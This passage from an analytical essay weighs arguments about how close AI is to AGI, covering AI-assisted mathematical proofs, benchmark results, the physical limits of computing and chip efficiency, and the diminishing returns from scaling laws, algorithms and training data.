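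No human yet understands the whole argument, so the second of Aaronson's two reasons is missing here, but the checks leave no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true. On the same day, a 940-page draft proof written by a human appeared, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. The result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

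Other proofs needed much less guidance. In October OpenAI released more than 370 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The proof makes it difficult to maintain Schlereth's claim that an algorithm can't produce a new conceptual framework, unless "new" is defined in a way that also excludes most of what mathematicians do.

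Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well because a proof checker can consistently mark a proof right or wrong. Bachman thinks fine art can never provide that kind of reward. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about work that nobody can grade as consistently.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box. The translator has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, and he thought it absurd to expect a machine to have such knowledge. He was right that good translation requires general knowledge, but his prediction that machines would never acquire it held for only about half a century. Language models now handle sentences like this, including newly invented ones,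 which are a better test because his example is in so many textbooks.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even a model that solved a game would need many more moves than a person. It tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of moves on each level as the human baseline. The forecast proved wrong about six months later, when GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer moves than this baseline on 96 percent of levels and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

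A failure on a given date proves little, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that Claude tried to solve the problem and failed, only raising the share known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have been true, but the proof came three months later.

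Experts have also misjudged how hard the problems are. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

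Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has a mixed record. In 2022 he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. That prediction looks doubtful, with more than two years to go. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no robot has publicly done.

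Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive when it came out. He also predicted that it would do best where answers can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. The prediction seems right so far.

### Where current systems are weak

OpenAI's own numbers fit that forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on an ordinary computer, the model scored 72.6 percent, with tasks that took it roughly 40 minutes each. More than a quarter of its attempts therefore fell short. Suppose a job consists of ten such tasks and a single failure ruins it. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing the job is

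0.726¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percent. To finish half of such jobs, the model would need a success rate of 93 percent on each task. Real work is more forgiving when the model or a supervisor notices a mistake in time. The rate is also improving: the previous model scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes per task.

User complaints suggest the same thing, though they don't establish a failure rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, reports that users were finding faults in the model just as it reached its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

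Learning on the job is partly solved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard without training any parameters on the test games. The system tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files, which it can still read after its working memory fills up and restarts. This is learning from experience in the ordinary sense, at least within a game.

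It is unclear whether relying on notes would work for a year in an office. A new employee gradually improves at many skills, including many that nobody could write down, whereas a model that relies on notes starts each session with the same parameters and has to find the right note. The difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups suggests how much performance depends on memory: GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 36 points lower when it could keep only its notes, even though the games are far shorter than any job.

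Physical work is the largest gap for anyone who, like Dettmers, counts it as part of AGI. None of the tests and proofs above involves a body. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to give computers adult-level reasoning than the perception and movement of a one-year-old, and this still fits the results well. Landgrebe and Smith think the gap is permanent. They argue that practical skill operates below consciousness and that suitable training data could never exist.

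People have written trillions of words but have left no comparable record of what their hands feel as they work. A robot can produce its own data by trying things, much as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. But AlphaZero could play many games at once without risk, while a robot learning to cook has to practice in real time and will break some plates. Simulated kitchens are faster and cheaper, though skills learned in one may fail in a real kitchen, where things slip, bend and spill slightly differently.

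## Physical limits on computing and the slowing improvement of chips

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a calculation uses, and today's AI chips use far more than that. Engineers reach other limits much sooner, including the energy needed to move data, and Dettmers bases his case against AGI on those.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. The minimum amount can be derived by imagining a one-bit memory, a box that contains a single gas molecule. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means ensuring that the molecule ends up in the left half, wherever it started. One way is to push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle of the box.

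The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes work. A one-molecule gas in a volume v has an average pressure of kT/v, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the volume from V to V/2, slowly and at a constant temperature, therefore takes at least

∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all this work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, it comes to

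1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Any device that erases an unknown bit at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at room temperature.

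The Landauer limit applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise 0, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Reversible computing avoids such steps by keeping enough information to run every calculation backwards. In principle it could use less energy than the limit, but it would need a very different kind of chip.

### Chips and brains against the limit

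Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so it uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The company's B300, from 2025, performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and draws 1,100 watts, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The B300 therefore uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 85 million times the Landauer limit.

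The real gap is much smaller, because one operation involves many bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result destroys at least 8 bits, and actual circuits destroy more. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) start from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch each time. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000. Transistors also need a safety margin, because heat would constantly flip bits held at the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. With ten erasures per operation and a hundredfold margin, the gap shrinks from 85 million to 85,000.

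The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At full speed, it performs 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If each operation erases 16 bits, the data centre erases over three times as many bits a second as the brain could. A lack of raw computing power is therefore a poor reason to think a data centre can't match a brain. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a computer may need many operations to imitate one event in a neuron, and because nobody knows which program to run.

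Estimates of what the brain computes are far lower than this ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of a single H100 chip, which draws 35 times as much power as the brain. Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The largest data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much power as 50 million brains.

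### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Most of a chip's energy goes into getting numbers to the circuits that use them. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of lecture slides by a Stanford computer architect, gives these costs in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule:

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit numbers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
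| Read from the nearest store on the chip | 10 |
| Read from the farthest store on the chip | 100 |
| Read from memory outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

The figures date from 2016, and an H100 now uses about 0.7 picojoules for a whole 16-bit operation. But fetching data still takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. In more recent figures that Ho and colleagues collected, the arithmetic takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80.

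Sending a bit takes energy because it means charging a wire. The energy is ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the wire holds per volt. Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so sending a bit one centimetre at 0.7 volts takes about 0.5 picojoules, more than three times as much as the arithmetic. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but they hardly affect the capacitance of a centimetre of wire, which stayed the same from 2007 to 2022.

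Engineers work around this by using each number many times after reading it from memory. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes two billion operations on only two million numbers. Chips increasingly depend on such reuse. By Hennessy's figures, the second version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, could perform 77 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and the seventh version can perform 312. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit calculations on Nvidia's data-centre chips had grown by 62 percent a year since 2007, while the speed of reading from memory had grown by only 23 percent a year.

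Answering a single user reuses numbers far less than training does. To produce one token, a model must read every parameter it uses, but it performs only about two operations with each. With 16-bit parameters, that is one operation per byte, so a chip that could do 312 operations per byte would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies solve this by answering hundreds of users at once, which lets them use each parameter they read for all of those users.

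### How much room is left

Forethought estimates that better chips could raise effective compute by about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about 6 in total if they approached the Landauer limit. It estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods.

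The 2 orders of magnitude come from Ho and colleagues, who estimated how efficient an ordinary digital chip could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires, and gave each input a range of possible values. For example, the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6, and the length of wire per transistor from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190. Drawing random values from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They divided this by 16 to get the limit for 16-bit numbers, since the size of a multiplying circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. The result was about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

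The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of 5 in either direction, which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold for the remaining improvement. It excludes reversible chips, optical connections and designs that calculate inside the memory, any of which might exceed it.

To get the 6 orders of magnitude, Forethought assumes 10 bit erasures per operation, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule at the Landauer limit. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so the gap is about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Including the safety margin for reliable storage would reduce the gap by 1 or 2 orders of magnitude.

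The software figure is the least certain. Forethought projected that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, 5 orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. If each of the model's calculations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution did not optimise brains for learning from the best possible data. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

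The starting point was probably too high. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI finds that the compute for leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since then, which suggests about 3 × 10²⁷. The first step would then be 3.5 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Either way, these figures are upper limits and don't show how fast anyone will approach them or how much improvement AGI requires.

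### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers doesn't rely on the Landauer limit. His essay argues that useful improvements to chips have almost run out already:

1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring distant data together, and this gets relatively more expensive as transistors shrink.
2. Linear progress takes exponential resources, so each equal step forward costs several times as much as the one before.
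3. GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, used to cancel this out by getting exponentially better. Their performance per dollar peaked around 2018.
4. The gains since then came from one-off features, such as calculating with fewer bits, and these are used up. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. A better kind of neural network won't help much, because the transformer is already close to the physical optimum.
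6. Scaling therefore now costs exponentially more, and developers have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".
7. Training data for robots are too expensive to collect, so AI won't master the physical work that his definition of AGI includes.

The first premise is largely right, though he exaggerates it. He writes that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area and that the circuits that do the calculating take up a trivial share. In Hennessy's breakdown of the second TPU, from 2017, memory takes up 44 percent of the area and the calculating circuits 39 percent.

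He supports the premise by comparing computers to human brains, which he argues can't get any bigger. A pregnant woman has to feed both her own brain and her baby's, and he says her gut can't absorb enough energy for larger ones. He thinks digital computation is close to "the same limits". But digestion doesn't limit a data centre, whose owner can connect another power line if the grid can supply enough power.

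Companies have scaled training mostly by spending more money, contrary to the third premise. Dettmers writes that costs used to be roughly linear because chips kept improving, but the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year even while chips were improving, according to Epoch AI. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and better performance per dollar has recently contributed a factor of only about 1.5 to that growth. If chips stopped improving tomorrow and spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would still grow about 3.5-fold a year. Scaling would slow down, but it would continue until money, factories or electricity ran short.

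Dettmers asserts the fifth premise without demonstrating it. He reasons that a transformer combines the simplest ways of processing nearby information and gathering distant information, but he does not calculate how far it is from the optimum. In the seventh, he partly confuses what is possible with what is worth doing. He remarks that nobody has solved the problem of stitching sleeves to T-shirts, that solving it has little economic value, and that he would rather fold his own laundry. Those are reasons companies might not bother to build robots for these tasks.

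The step from the sixth premise to the conclusion also has a gap. Even if scaling ends in 2027, models might be good enough by then, at least for an AGI that only has to do work at a computer. To rule that out, Dettmers would need to estimate how much compute AGI requires, and he doesn't. Hennessy relies on much the same facts about hardware, and agrees that the easy gains are "largely harvested" and that scaling existing models alone probably won't be enough. Yet he suggests in his slides, with a question mark, that AGI may be 5 to 10 years away.

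### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week in a post. He is also a vice president at Together AI, which sells access to AI chips and so profits if customers believe more computing is worth buying. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes his post, developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs use about 20 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, and chips used to answer users' requests often run at less than 10 percent.

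Fu also argues that models are a lagging indicator of hardware progress. Developers trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, so those models are weak evidence of what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips can do. He expects a further gain from training with 4-bit numbers.

These gains are real, but they too can be made only once. Going from 20 percent of theoretical speed to 100 percent would multiply training compute by 5, which is one year's growth at the recent rate. On a B300, calculating with 4-bit numbers is about three times as fast as with 8-bit numbers. Together, the two gains would cover less than two years of growth even if developers could achieve them in full. They can't, because chips stand idle partly while waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Fu's figures are therefore a good reason to expect any wall a year or two later, but they don't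 show that there is no wall.

The two men disagree less about what AI is good for. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, both described AI agents as already useful, and Dettmers advised listeners to use agents or be left behind.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Dettmers's history is partly wrong, because three of the six features he says kept GPUs improving after 2018 were introduced earlier. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic and faster memory stacked next to the processor in 2016, and Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one operation) in 2017. That leaves only a circuit for moving data and the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats to explain the improvement after 2018.

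Performance per dollar has not peaked either. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power buyers got per dollar spent on new AI chips, after inflation, rose by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent). The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits used for each value it processes, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement. On this measure, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200 in late 2025 bought 2.2 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100 in early 2023.

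Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A flat stretch of a year or more is therefore weak evidence that improvement has stopped permanently.

Over a longer period, progress has slowed. Epoch AI's figures imply that the A100 of 2020 delivered about ten times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016, and the GB300 of 2025 about 3.6 times that of the A100. Annual growth fell from nearly 80 percent to about 30 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues report growth of 41 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, but they fitted a single trend to all their data from 2007 to 2025, so their figure can't show whether progress slowed after 2018.

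Their results for memory support Dettmers. The rate at which a chip can read its memory, per dollar, has grown by only about 8 percent a year. They also agree with him that manufacturers can't keep cutting the number of bits used to represent each number. Nvidia has already gone from 32 bits to 4, which leaves little to cut.

Some of the differences in price between chips come from profit margins rather than physics. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition cut that margin, computing would get cheaper even without better chips.

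Energy efficiency gives Dettmers his best evidence. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency had historically doubled about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year. The step from the H100 to the B300 was much smaller. If the B300 follows the usual pattern, in which halving the bits doubles the speed, it performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

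| | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3-fold |
| Power | 700 W | 1,100 W | 1.6-fold |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10¹² | 1.4-fold |

A 1.4-fold gain in three years is about 13 percent a year. The B300 looks far better at 4 bits, where it reaches 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule, but most of that advantage comes from using shorter numbers. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and Nvidia may have given up some efficiency for speed. Still, a gain this small is what we would expect if the one-off features had been hiding a slowdown.

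If the energy efficiency of chips improved by 40 percent a year, the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think is left would run out in about 16 years. At 13 percent a year, it would take more than 40. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing, which reduces the effect of the slowdown. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it continuously for five years cost about $3,000. But if chips became ten times cheaper without becoming more efficient, electricity would make up half the cost and limit further savings.

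### Is the forecast holding?

Dettmers's essay, published on 10 December 2025, gave scaling one or two more years, which means until some time between December 2026 and December 2027. So far there is no sign of scaling ending. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing 5-fold a year, although that figure is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent change. Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar stops at the end of 2025, so it can't show whether chips have stopped improving since then.

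Some evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are still improving. Epoch AI reports that between the second and third quarters, the number of TPUs shipped by Broadcom for Google rose by about 65 percent, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20 percent more powerful than three months earlier, though the figures don't include prices.

The essay also repeated a suggestion that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, after which meaningful improvements might stop. That has turned out to be wrong. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is also evidence against a plateau. Dettmers could answer that these gains came from better training methods rather than scale,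 and the index can't separate the two. But the source of the gains doesn't matter for his conclusion, which was about AGI.

Slowing growth in the supply of AI chips does suggest a slowdown before his deadline. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. If the largest training runs keep growing 5-fold a year, their share of new chips will double every year. Developers can sustain this for a while by training for longer or giving a single model more of their chips, but not indefinitely.

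## Diminishing returns from better algorithms and more data

Developers who can't get enough chips can still do more with the ones they have by improving their algorithms and training data. Many sceptics think these improvements are running out too, or that each one costs far more than the last. How much this matters for AGI depends on what counts as progress.

### A scaling law in numbers

A scaling law is a measured relation between a model's error and its size, training data and compute. Researchers usually measure error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model with a loss of 2.09 typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2.09), or about 12 percent.

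DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use it in this form:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third as it reads more. The 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because most sentences could continue in several ways. If a developer splits the compute C between size and data in the best way, reaching a loss of L takes

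C ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Each row below cuts the loss by another 0.1:

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Compute (FLOP) | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 12.4% | 2.1 × 10²² | |
| 1.99 | 13.7% | 1.4 × 10²³ | 6.5-fold |
| 1.89 | 15.1% | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 14-fold |
| 1.79 | 16.7% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 90-fold |

The last step halves the distance to the floor, and under this law any such halving takes about 90 times (2^6.5) as much compute. The exact amounts depend on where the floor is. Other researchers' estimates of the floor for similar text range from 1.68 to 2.01, and if it is above 1.79, no amount of compute would reach the value in the last row.

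### Where the slogan is true

Dettmers's slogan that linear progress needs exponential resources describes this table fairly well. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. OpenAI's charts use logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes a very slow decline in loss look like an encouraging straight line. Under those laws, loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of compute, so halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have already halved the loss this way once, and that after one more halving it is probably "game over".

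The million-fold figure is so much larger than the 90-fold one mainly because OpenAI's law sets no minimum for the loss. It gives the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, whereas the Chinchilla law gives the increase needed to halve only the part that a better model could remove.

Returns have diminished in this sense since the first language models. Gwern therefore proposes in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* reserving the phrase for returns worse than the known scaling laws predict. That seems right, because diminishing returns that anyone could have predicted from a chart in 2020 aren't evidence of a new obstacle.

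### Why error is not usefulness

From the top of the table to the bottom, compute grows about 8,000-fold, while the typical probability of the right token rises only from 12 to 17 percent. But the top row has about a fifteenth of the compute used for GPT-3, and the bottom row has several times the usual estimates for GPT-4, so models trained at those two levels would differ enormously in what they could do.

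Part of the explanation is that long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a model in which Ord assumes an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour ones. Halving its failure rate would let it complete half of all two-hour tasks, and each further halving would double that task length again.

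Benchmark data allow a rough estimate of how capability grows with training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty predicts the model's score. On this scale, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

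But capability on this scale also rises with the logarithm of what METR calls a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Combining the two relations gives

time horizon ∝ compute^0.62

Ten times as much compute therefore makes the time horizon about four times as long. Returns still diminish, but far less steeply than the slogan implies. The exponent is uncertain because Ho and colleagues had to estimate the effect of compute from three families of Llama models. Depending on the family, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon between 3 and 5.5 times as long.

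### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute is needed to reach the same level of capability. In 2024 Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI estimated that language models had improved by about 3-fold a year, or 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher:

- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, get about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 37.
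- Ho and colleagues get about 6-fold from their capability scale, with a range of 1 to 50.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, counting improvements in reinforcement learning and other later training. Its 80 percent interval is 2 to 50, and it adds that the guess may depend on what the author had for breakfast.

These ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. With so few data points, the estimates can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A naive calculation would treat that as a 5-fold gain in compute efficiency in a month, which compounds to 5¹² (about 244 million) in a year.

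Even a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. Epoch AI points out that this rate would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

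The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each step instead of after it. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) 1.17-fold. Changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made a difference of less than 5 percent.

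The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch to transformers, gave a 21.7-fold improvement over the older kind of network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

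Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with scale by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. LSTMs, the leading language models before transformers, read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. As compute C increased, the part of the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. At these rates, halving this part of the loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer.

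The transformer's advantage grows with compute. It was 7.9-fold at a high loss, 29-fold at a lower one, and by extrapolation about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. A transformer with four parts changed back to early versions had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

Another gain that depends on scale came from the Chinchilla law itself. OpenAI's 2020 laws had led developers to spend most of their extra compute on bigger models. DeepMind found that they should increase size and data about equally, and the cost of following the older advice grows as training runs get larger. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate these gains:

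| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it comes from extending lines fitted to tiny models by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the fit at the small end unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Transformers and the better balance account for most of the gain across that range.

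The result partly answers Ord's argument that a year of algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for every step by the same factor but doesn't improve the underlying scaling law. That describes most of the small improvements, but the transformer changed the law's exponent.

It also means that measured progress can continue without any new inventions. A modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as developers add compute, because LSTMs make such poor use of it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large transformers with the same design would appear to improve by 63 percent a year if measured against LSTMs, but would show no improvement if measured against a plain transformer.

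### If compute growth slows

If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a shortage of chips would slow them too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the effect using an earlier version of the paper, which had somewhat higher figures. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the slower rate is probably too optimistic as a forecast, since nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to transformers.

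Leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year on the capability scale, of which better algorithms would provide about 0.30 at fixed compute. If compute stopped growing and the algorithmic gains halved, models would gain 0.15 units a year, a little over a quarter of the present rate. Progress would continue but slow severely, with time horizons growing by about 70 percent a year instead of more than sevenfold.

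A slowdown in compute growth could also make new methods harder to find. A method that depends on scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, so researchers without the compute for a large one might discard it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) suggested that compute growth might slow by around 2029, and that AI progress might slow two or three years later.

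Some evidence weighs against such a close link. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of the progress people credit to algorithms comes from better training data. An experiment published in September 2026 supports this for small models. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years, trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while newer designs cut it 3.7-fold.

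Together, the newest design and the newest data improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with the ablations, the separate gains did not simply multiply. If they had, the improvement would have been about 44-fold (12 × 3.7).

The data improved largely because researchers learned to filter web pages. In 2019 the data set was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers were training classifiers to pick out useful pages from the whole web. Filtering may help the largest models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well and need far more text than strict filtering leaves. Researchers also can't keep improving the data indefinitely by filtering the same web.

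### Running out of text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

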